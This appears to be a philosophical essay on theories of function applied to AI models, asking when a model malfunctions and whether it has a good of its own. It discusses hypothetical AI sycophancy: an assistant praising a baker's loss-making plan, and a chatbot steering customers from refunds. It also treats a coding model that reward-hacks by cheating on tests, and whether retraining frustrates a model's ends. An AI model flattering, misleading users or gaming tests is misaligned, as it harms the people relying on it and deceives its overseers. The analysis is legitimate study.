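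The concrete example is not decisive, because a selected-effects theorist may be able to explain it too. If Roman builders kept using their mixture because earlier harbours had lasted, the plates help to explain why they made more of it. The two theories disagree only about the first batch. On Williams's account, its minerals already had the function of forming plates if the builders wanted the concrete to withstand the sea. A theorist who requires past success must say that the plates in that batch were a lucky accident. Both answers seem defensible for concrete, where the builders may just have been lucky in their choice of ingredients.

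Williams wants functions mainly to explain what the internal states of AI systems represent, and he sets three requirements for a theory of functions that can do this. One is *normativity*, which means the theory must distinguish a component that fails at its job from one that merely plays another role. Cummins's theory does not provide this distinction, but deployment gives a basis for it because a deployed system is supposed to do something. Cummins's theory can be used to explain how a chatbot comes to flatter its customers, but if nobody wants it to, its parts do not get deployment functions from contributing to the flattery.

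His second requirement is that the theory allow for misrepresentation. If a component whose function is to carry information about sale items becomes active when a customer asks about a full-price coat, it misrepresents the coat as being on sale.

Williams thinks that etiological functions meet both of these requirements but fail the third, *explanatory relevance*. Researchers who look inside models usually want to predict failures, correct them and build models that serve people better. He argues that the relevant fact for these aims is how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from what training reinforced.

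In an earlier paper, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a short time, few people have heard. A language model asked for the capital says "Warsaw". This is a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict what people would write, since most would still write "Warsaw". Williams explored the idea, drawn from Shea's theory, that training history determines which task the model has. This suggests that a model with only pretraining makes no mistake by saying "Warsaw".

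On the deployment account, a system's training doesn't affect its components' functions. If a travel agency uses the same model to answer factual questions, "Warsaw" is an error, and the components responsible for it have malfunctioned. Even the components of a network with randomly generated weights would acquire functions as soon as the agency deployed it. This seems right for anyone who has to repair the system, because a given fault will need the same repair whatever the origin of the weights.

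### Broken components

Williams's proposal is too recent to have attracted much published criticism, but applying his definitions to cases brings out several difficulties.

Under one definition, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function *by doing F*. A component that no longer does F then no longer has that function, so it can't count as failing to perform it. Cummins's definition has the same problem with a heart that cannot pump. Williams does say that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, so whether a component that no longer does F is malfunctioning depends on what makes a contribution characteristic.

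The word "malfunction" is clear enough for occasional failures. If a component correctly registers sale items in 990 conversations out of 1,000, that is its characteristic contribution, and it malfunctions in the other ten. But a later round of training might damage the component so badly that it never registers a sale item again. Calling this a malfunction means comparing the component with what it used to be, which makes its function depend on the system's training history, and Williams wants to leave that history out. He could instead say that the component has lost its function and that only the chatbot is faulty. This gives up some of the normativity he claims for components, though an engineer could still use this description to find out what to repair.

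### Conflicting purposes

A shop might instruct its chatbot to steer customers away from refunds. Customers use it to find out whether they can get one, and its developers designed it to give true and relevant answers. By Williams's definition the chatbot has all three functions, since designing, deploying or using a system is enough to give it a function. A component that detects when a customer is entitled to a refund and keeps the chatbot off the subject is then doing its job for the shop, although from the customer's point of view that component is what goes wrong.

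If a system's function is what it is supposed to do, this chatbot is supposed both to tell customers about refunds and to avoid telling them. Many things have more than one function, as a penknife does, but these two conflict. The abstract does not discuss such conflicts. P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, lists among its research questions the role of user and designer intentions in shaping the functions of components.

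One solution is to specify whose purposes one has in mind. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes a representation for someone from a representation *per se*, and one can distinguish functions in the same way. The chatbot's function for the shop is to avoid refunds, while its function for customers is to help them find out about refunds. This creates little difficulty for interpretability researchers, because they usually know whose complaint they are investigating. But it means that the chatbot may have no single function.

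Another possibility is to look for a standard in the artifact itself. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that mechanisms that compensate for disturbances can define what counts as broken. If they all work to keep the same thing stable, the system is broken when it loses that thing, even if no designer had this in mind. Language models have such mechanisms. In the Hydra effect, later layers make up for a disabled one. But in that experiment they restored the score of the token the model already favoured. The same mechanism might restore a false answer as readily as a true one, so it would be a poor guide to whether the chatbot had treated its customers properly.

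### Fraudulent uses and withdrawn models

Using a system to do something does not seem to be enough to give it that function. Burglars regularly use crowbars, but we don't think that crowbars are for burglary. If use were enough, a criminal who used a language model to trick pensioners out of their savings would give it the function of defrauding them. The components that make its messages sound warm would have the function of winning victims' trust, and the model would fail at one of its functions whenever it refused to help with the fraud.

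Williams could accept the result and reply that ascribing a function to something does not mean approving of it. A thumbscrew is for causing pain, and one that does not hurt is defective. But the thumbscrew was made for that purpose, while the fraudster has found a use for something that other people made. Counting only the uses that designers recommend would exclude the fraud, but also harmless uses that no designer foresaw, which Williams's definition is meant to include. Houkes and Vermaas's condition that people communicate the plan does not help much either, because fraudsters can share their methods.

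Models that nobody uses raise the opposite problem. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Suppose nobody has run it since. If only current purposes count, the model has no deployment function, and a researcher who examines a stored copy to find out why it flattered people is not investigating a malfunction. Intuitions about retired artifacts vary. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* considers the bent metal strip in a thermostat, whose function is to measure temperature because someone put it there to do that. If people used the strip for something else, it would seem to lose that function. But a lighthouse that has been dark for decades still seems to be for guiding ships.

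The natural reading of the definition is that a function from deployment or use ends when the deployment or use does, while a function from design remains because the designers did design the system for it. On this reading, the withdrawn model was still designed to give good answers, so the researcher is right to call its flattery a fault. Deployment functions then also depend partly on history, though on the history of people's purposes instead of training.

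### Whether training history helps to explain failures

Training history is also more useful to interpretability researchers than Williams's third requirement suggests. McCoy and colleagues used what pretraining had rewarded to predict which coded messages language models would fail to decode. Someone who knew only what the models were used for would have had no reason to expect more mistakes on messages with unlikely wording.

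Williams has a good reply. McCoy and colleagues used the training task to explain the errors, but the answers counted as errors because of the decoding task. Some of them may have been quite reasonable as predictions of text. So researchers who want to predict a model's failures need to know about its training, but they don't have to base its function on that training. A selected-effects theorist can answer that a function should also explain why a part is present and works as it does, which a function given in deployment isn't meant to explain.

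### Whether selection can account for intentions

Selected-effects theorists can trace the functions that designers give to objects back to natural selection, so designers' intentions need not be a rival source of functions. Natural selection presumably kept the brain mechanisms that form intentions because people often did what they intended and benefited from it. Millikan can therefore say that an intention has the derived function of bringing about what the person intends. An object made to carry out the intention inherits this function, much as the chameleon's pattern inherits one from its skin. Millikan accepts that tools have derived functions from their makers' purposes, in addition to any direct functions they have from being copied. On this account even the first telephone has a proper function, which removes the main objection from inventions.

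Preston worried in her 1998 article that such derived functions would blur the difference between what a thing is for and what somebody happens to do with it. If every intention creates a proper function, a chair might acquire the function of a ladder whenever someone stands on it to change a light bulb. The inheritance rule gives some protection, because only what a person produces in carrying out an intention inherits a function from it, and someone who stands on a chair has not produced the chair.

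This also handles the fraudster better than Williams's definition does. He did not make the model, so the model doesn't inherit his purpose of defrauding people, but the messages he gets it to write do. If he trained a copy of an open model on successful scams and sold it to other criminals, that copy would be for fraud. The shop did not make the model either, but it wrote the instructions and connected the model to its website, so the resulting chatbot can inherit the function of handling returns, while the model inside it does not. Grzankowski and colleagues would probably agree, since the shop has adapted the chatbot to its new use, much as the manufacturer adapted Play-Doh.

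A drawback of the derived account is that use alone never gives a system a function, however successful the use is. Historians might use a model for years to translate medieval charters without altering it. Translating charters would then be only a causal role of the model, as lubricating is for WD-40. Williams's account is more useful to those historians, because it gives them a standard by which the model can malfunction.

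Derived functions are less informative about components. Every component would inherit the same function from the engineers, to help the chatbot answer correctly, which is as vague as helping to lower the loss. To say that one component is for registering sale items, one has to find out how it helps. This is Williams's second definition with a different source for the purpose. The two accounts could therefore be combined, so that the engineers' intentions determine the system's function and an analysis of the network determines the functions of its parts. This would not answer Hurshman if he requires beliefs about each component, but it shows that the requirement is optional.

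Capraru goes further and gives a single definition for organisms and artifacts. It uses the idea of a *homestate*, a state that something tends to reach from many starting points because it adjusts to disturbances. A pigeon blown off course still finds its way home, and a guided missile corrects its path to the target. On Capraru's theory, the way a thing came about can place it under a norm to have some effect and thereby help its *originators* reach their homestates. The originators are whatever produced the thing by this sort of adjusting activity, and they can be organisms, groups, institutions or sophisticated artifacts. A heart contributes to the homestates of an animal, and a spoon to those of the people who make it.

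On Capraru's theory, a training run could also count as an originator, because it adjusts to disturbances. If someone slightly scrambled the weights halfway through, later steps would usually bring the loss down again. A circuit in a coding model could therefore have two originators: the engineers, who want working programs, and the training run, which tends towards higher scores. When special-casing raises the score but produces a useless program, the circuit serves the training run at the engineers' expense. The theory brings intentions and training under one definition, but a model's developers would still have to explain why their homestate, rather than the training run's, determines the circuit's function.

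## From a function to a standard for a good model

A thing's function gives people a standard for judging it. A good kettle, for example, boils water well. For a language model, the standard depends on which function one thinks it has, and the same answer can be good by the standard of one function and bad by the standard of another.

A baker who is thinking of opening a second shop tells an AI assistant that she expects to sell 200 loaves a day at a profit of £1.50 each, and that rent and wages will come to £400 a day. She asks whether the shop would make money. The assistant congratulates her on a solid plan and says it would, but on her figures the shop would lose £100 a day.

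Suppose the developers wanted the assistant to give true answers. In its pretraining text, people who share their plans mostly receive encouragement. In post-training, the raters seldom checked anyone's sums and gave higher marks to encouraging replies. The baker is using the assistant to check her figures.

| What fixes the function | The assistant's function | Verdict on the answer | What would change the verdict |
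|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | None by itself, only a role within some larger system | No verdict | A purpose taken from another source |
| Designers' intentions | Giving true answers | Malfunctioning | Designers who wanted an assistant that cheers people up |
| Training loss | Predicting text | Functioning | Training text in which people usually point out such mistakes |
| Post-training targets | Pleasing the raters | Functioning | Raters who checked the sums and marked flattery down |
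| Role in use | Checking the baker's figures | Malfunctioning | A user who only wants encouragement |

Judging a model by its training loss means judging its probabilities. If encouragement follows such questions 80 per cent of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.8 predicts perfectly, and it will still write a discouraging reply one time in five. Neither reply is a mistake by this standard, so reading one answer cannot show that a text predictor is faulty.

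On the other views too, a false answer doesn't prove that an assistant has malfunctioned. Graham distinguishes working normally from fulfilling a function. A car on a garage lift may be in perfect order although it can't take anyone anywhere. Similarly, if the baker had mistyped her costs as £40, the assistant could have done the sum correctly and still misled her.

Graham also points out that on a selected-effects theory there are no failures without earlier successes. Suppose no version of the assistant ever spotted a loss in a business plan during training. Unless spotting losses belongs to some broader ability that training rewarded, it is not the assistant's function, and missing a loss is not a malfunction. The designers can still hold the assistant to the standard of spotting losses, as they can set standards for any new invention.

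### Misaligned or malfunctioning

Researchers call a model *misaligned* when what it tends to do, or what it aims at, conflicts with what its developers or users want. By this definition, the flattering assistant is misaligned whichever theory of function is right. But if post-training fixed its function, and the raters rewarded flattery, it is also working properly when it flatters.

A model can also malfunction without being misaligned. When checking the baker's figures, the assistant might multiply 200 by 1.50 and get 500. Its developers would call this a fault, but few people would call it misalignment. To the baker, this wrong answer looks the same as a misaligned one. One could tell them apart by presenting the same figures to the assistant as a competitor's plan. If it then reports a loss of £100 a day, it can do the sum, and it must have answered differently before because the plan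 was the baker's own.

If designers' intentions fix the function, any tendency that goes against those intentions is a malfunction, so misalignment with the designers is one kind of malfunction. Misalignment with users need not be a malfunction. A company might design an assistant to flatter customers into spending more, and that assistant would work as intended while acting against the interests of the people who rely on it.

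Some people would reserve "misaligned" for systems with goals of their own. On Butlin's account, a system can have a function without having a goal, so a model could have the function of flattering people without trying to flatter anyone. Such a model would be misaligned only in the weaker sense that its behaviour is not what people want.

The distinction matters when developers decide what to change. If the scores rewarded flattery, more training with the same scores will probably strengthen it, but such training may help if the scores were right and the model is bad at arithmetic.

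### The same weights with a different past

The simplest way to get another assistant like this one is to copy its weights file. Companies routinely run many copies of a model at once, and selected-effects theorists can say that the copies share the original's functions, because copying a file meets Millikan's condition that a change in the original would have produced the same change in the copy. The components that flatter the baker are in the copy because they won approval in training. Designers' intentions may not carry over so easily. A researcher might copy the assistant to study flattery, and if her copy became frank, she would think something had gone wrong with it.

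Next, suppose a computer produced the same file at random. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the odds are one in 2 to the power of 112 billion, so nobody will ever come across one. Neither selection nor a designer would have shaped this model. As with Swampman's heart, its flattery would therefore be neither a success nor a failure. If the baker started using it to check her figures, the same answer would be a malfunction under Williams's definition.

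A smaller model trained on the assistant's outputs has different weights but may flatter people in much the same way. Feedback rewarded it for matching the larger model's answers, whether or not they pleased anyone, so on Shea's and Butlin's accounts the function of its flattery is to match those answers. On Millikan's theory, however, its flattery can count as a kind of copy, because the smaller model would have been frank if the larger one had been. If the developers chose to imitate the larger model because it had pleased people, the copy's function is still to please.

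Engineers could also take a checkpoint from before the assistant learned to flatter and edit by hand the weights that differ from the assistant's. If they enter the assistant's values, they have made another copy of it. If they work out the changes themselves because they want a flattering assistant, the flattery is there by design and has no function from training.

Engineers might instead transplant a component from a different model. Graham discusses a similar case in the theory of knowledge, where an alien's organ whose function is to form true beliefs is grafted onto a human brain. He holds that the organ does not give warrant to the human's beliefs, because the human did not acquire it in a way that generates functions for them. By this reasoning, a component that checks arithmetic in one network does not automatically keep that function in another, though the engineers' reasons for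 moving it could give it that function again.

Many people dislike the idea that two identical things can differ in function. Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, discuss a related principle, that if two things have the same internal properties, then things can be good or bad for both or for neither. They find it intuitive but reject it. On their theory, a flower that formed by pure chance would make nectar and attract insects, but it would not make nectar *in order to* attract them, and nothing would be good or bad for it. They accept this because they think only a theory based on selection explains why acid rain is bad for a maple tree. This reason carries less weight for neural networks, because few people are as confident that anything is bad for them.

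Other theories also allow identical weights to have different functions, since the designers, users or surrounding system may differ. Even on Cummins's theory, only the roles of a model's components stay the same, relative to the same ability of the model.

Selected-effects theories are unusual in allowing two assistants with the same weights and the same current uses to differ in whether they are malfunctioning. An inspector would need the training records to tell which one was malfunctioning. This counts against the theories if the label "malfunction" is supposed to help an engineer decide what to repair, because identical weights need identical repairs. It does not count against them as explanations of why the flattering components are there. The raters' approval is a large part of why the trained assistant has those components, while the random one has them by luck.

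### Aristotle's function argument

A thing can have a function without its being obvious why performing the function makes it good. The best-known attempt to connect the two is in Book 1 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which one online edition titles *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*. Aristotle wants to say what happiness consists in, since calling it the highest good tells us little. His word for function is *ergon*, which also means a thing's work or characteristic activity. The argument goes roughly like this:

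1. If a thing has a function, its good and its doing well lie in that function, as they do for a flute-player or a sculptor.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. This function must be special to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves a life of action involving reason.
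4. A good member of a kind has the same function as any other member but performs it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and an excellent one plays it well.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it in accordance with the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it.

Aristotle concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. He adds that this activity must last a complete life, because a short period of it does not make a person happy.

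Philosophers still argue about these steps. Jakub Jirsa holds in his 2025 book on the argument that it supports Aristotle's accounts of happiness, according to a 2026 review in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, "The function argument in Aristotle's ethics." In the 1970s, Bernard Williams objected to the third step, pointing out that humans are also distinctive in making fire and killing things for fun.

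In 1957 Peter Glassen objected that Aristotle confuses the goodness *of* a thing with what is good *for* it. Playing well makes someone a good lyre-player, but it does not follow that he is better off for it. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, argues that the Eudemian version of the argument reaches its conclusion without appealing to the human function, and so avoids a fallacy that critics allege in the Nicomachean version.

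Aristotle's argument needs whole organisms to have functions, and modern theories of function do not supply this. Selected-effects theories seldom give functions to whole organisms. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, cites Daniel Nicholson's explanation. Nicholson holds that ascribing a function to a thing implies that something else benefits from its operation, so organisms have functions only if they are also artifacts.

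Causal-role theories can give a person a function within a firm or a family, but they can just as easily give an informer a function within a police state, and they include no standard for doing the job well. An axe has a function as a whole and a standard for performing it well, but that function serves the woodcutter. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) notes that, for Aristotle, a living thing's function lies in its own nature and does not come from outside.

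### Is a trained model a special case?

In some ways a trained network fits Aristotle's argument better than a horse or an axe does. Natural selection favours particular traits over others, whereas the loss or reward in training depends on the output of the whole network. If feedback is enough to give something a function, the whole model has one, and the score provides a standard for how well the model performs it.

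If the raters rewarded pleasing replies, Aristotle's fourth step implies that a good assistant is one that pleases people skilfully, and that the baker received an excellent answer. This result is unwelcome, but the argument takes the function as given, so it cannot correct a bad one. Looking for what is special to the assistant does not help much either, because phones also predict words and search engines also answer questions, whereas writing fluent praise for any business plan may be rather distinctive of chatbots.

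The score also comes from outside the network. In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes natural things, which have a source of change within them, from products of craft. He reports Antiphon's remark that if a planted bed sprouted, it would produce wood, not another bed. An acorn grows by its own activity, but a network's weights do not adjust themselves.

Natural selection is just as external to a horse, so an outside origin cannot be the whole difference. A better contrast is that a horse keeps itself in existence by eating and healing its wounds. On the *organizational* theory of function, which Moosavi describes, this self-maintenance gives the horse's parts their functions. The heart pumps blood that feeds the whole body, including the heart's own cells, so it helps maintain the system that maintains it. A released model's components don't maintain the model in this way. The file containing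 the weights stays the same whether the assistant answers well or badly, and people decide whether to keep it.

### Virtues for machines

Some writers apply Aristotle's idea of virtue to AI systems without assuming that the systems' functions come from within. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) treats an artificial agent's virtues as the traits that let it carry out its function. A self-driving truck therefore needs different virtues from a robot that keeps children company. By the same reasoning, frankness is a virtue in an assistant that checks business plans, but it may matter less in one that plays a character in a game.

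Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025), in *Virtue in the Machine*, distinguish several kinds of virtue in Aristotle. The virtue of an eye is to see clearly, and an axe is good if it cuts well. Intellectual virtues concern reasoning and learning, and moral virtues concern character. They think AI systems can have most of these, but that moral virtue is debatable because it depends on freedom of choice, whereas a machine works towards ends set by others. They propose judging low-risk systems from the outside, by how they behave and what they contribute to society.

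They are more cautious about designing high-risk systems in this way. Their main example is border control, where a system may face a conflict between national security and the duty to protect asylum seekers. The system cannot deliberate about which matters more, so someone has to define its ultimate goal in advance. The example shows the limit of functional virtue, since the sharpness of an axe does not determine what anyone should cut with it. Groff and Symons (2023) also see a limit, arguing that full moral virtue in Aristotle's sense is hard to capture in a straightforward algorithm.

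*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a "constitution for the virtuous agent", a set of principles for an AI assistant based on the first four books of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under it, each agent's good lies in performing its role excellently. The assistant must not let popularity override a reasoned judgment of what is true, so the reply to the baker would clearly fail. But helping people is commendable only so far as it exercises the assistant's own virtues, and the assistant's ultimate good is its own rational flourishing.

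These principles still describe what people want from an assistant. They also rely on the inference that Glassen questioned, from performing well to being well off. Training an assistant to reason carefully and tell the baker the truth would make it a better assistant, but it might not make it any better off.

### Does a model have a good of its own?

Most environmental philosophers think that things can go well or badly for a tree, but not for a machine. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls this a central dogma of environmental ethics. Basl and Sandler argue against it using a selected-effects account of purpose. On that account, a tree's parts exist because of what such parts did for its ancestors, so the tree is a goal-directed system. A goal-directed system has a good of its own, which is whatever helps it reach its goals. Sunlight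 is therefore good for a maple, although the maple doesn't care about anything.

But the argument also seems to cover wheelbarrows. A wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because people selected that arrangement for a purpose. Basl and Sandler find no relevant difference between artifacts and living things. They think just pointing out that trees are alive begs the question. Computers also respond to threats, for instance by cooling themselves and removing viruses. It doesn't matter that people make artifacts for their own use, since people bred dogs to catch rats and it is still bad for a dog to break its leg.

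They conclude that artifacts have a good of their own too. They suggest that sitting in water would still be bad for our cast-iron pans if humans died out. But they add that something's having a good of its own does not by itself oblige anyone to take that good into account.

If this is right, a trained model also has a good of its own. Moosavi quotes a definition from Basl's 2019 book, on which something is good for an organism without feelings if it promotes an end for which there was selection. Applied to the assistant, this definition implies that flattering the baker is good for the assistant and that retraining it to be frank would frustrate its ends. Basl need not object to the retraining, because he thinks interests of this kind generally have no moral significance.

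Peter Singer and Joel Feinberg, among others, hold that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. On their view, rust can be bad for a car only in the sense that it is bad for the owner or for the car's performance. Basl and Sandler reply that a thing needs a mind to take an interest in something, but not to have an interest in it. The distinction is real, but it does not prove that a maple literally has interests. If a model could suffer, it would have interests for that reason, regardless of what its training had selected.

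Moosavi objects to the argument without relying on sentience. She says we can describe eyes as being for seeing without implying that the eyes benefit, since the person does. Even if past performance explains why a thing exists, that does not show the performance is good for anyone. She uses Mark Bedau's example of a stick that floats down a river and gets pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but the stick gains nothing from it.

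On Moosavi's account, anyone who ascribes a function assumes that someone or something benefits. The heart's pumping benefits the animal, and a car's ability to carry passengers benefits people. Some functions of an animal's parts do not depend on any benefit to outsiders, so the animal itself must benefit from them. Even a Merino sheep, which people bred for its wool, benefits from its legs and heart. Moosavi concludes that trees have interests and cars do not, but accepts that the argument depends on a theory that builds value into functions, which many philosophers of biology reject.

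On this account, the baker's assistant looks more like the car than the sheep, since its functions depend on its usefulness to people. Reward hacking is a harder case. A coding model that cheats on its tests gives its users useless programs and its developers misleading scores. The cheating can still be a function on a selected-effects theory, but on Moosavi's account it can be one only if somebody benefits, and there is no good reason to think the model is better off for passing a test. So on her account the cheating has no function, and we don't have to say that a cheating model is working properly. Her account does not rule out flattery as a function in the same way, because a company can profit from customers who feel good about their plans, even if the baker loses her money.
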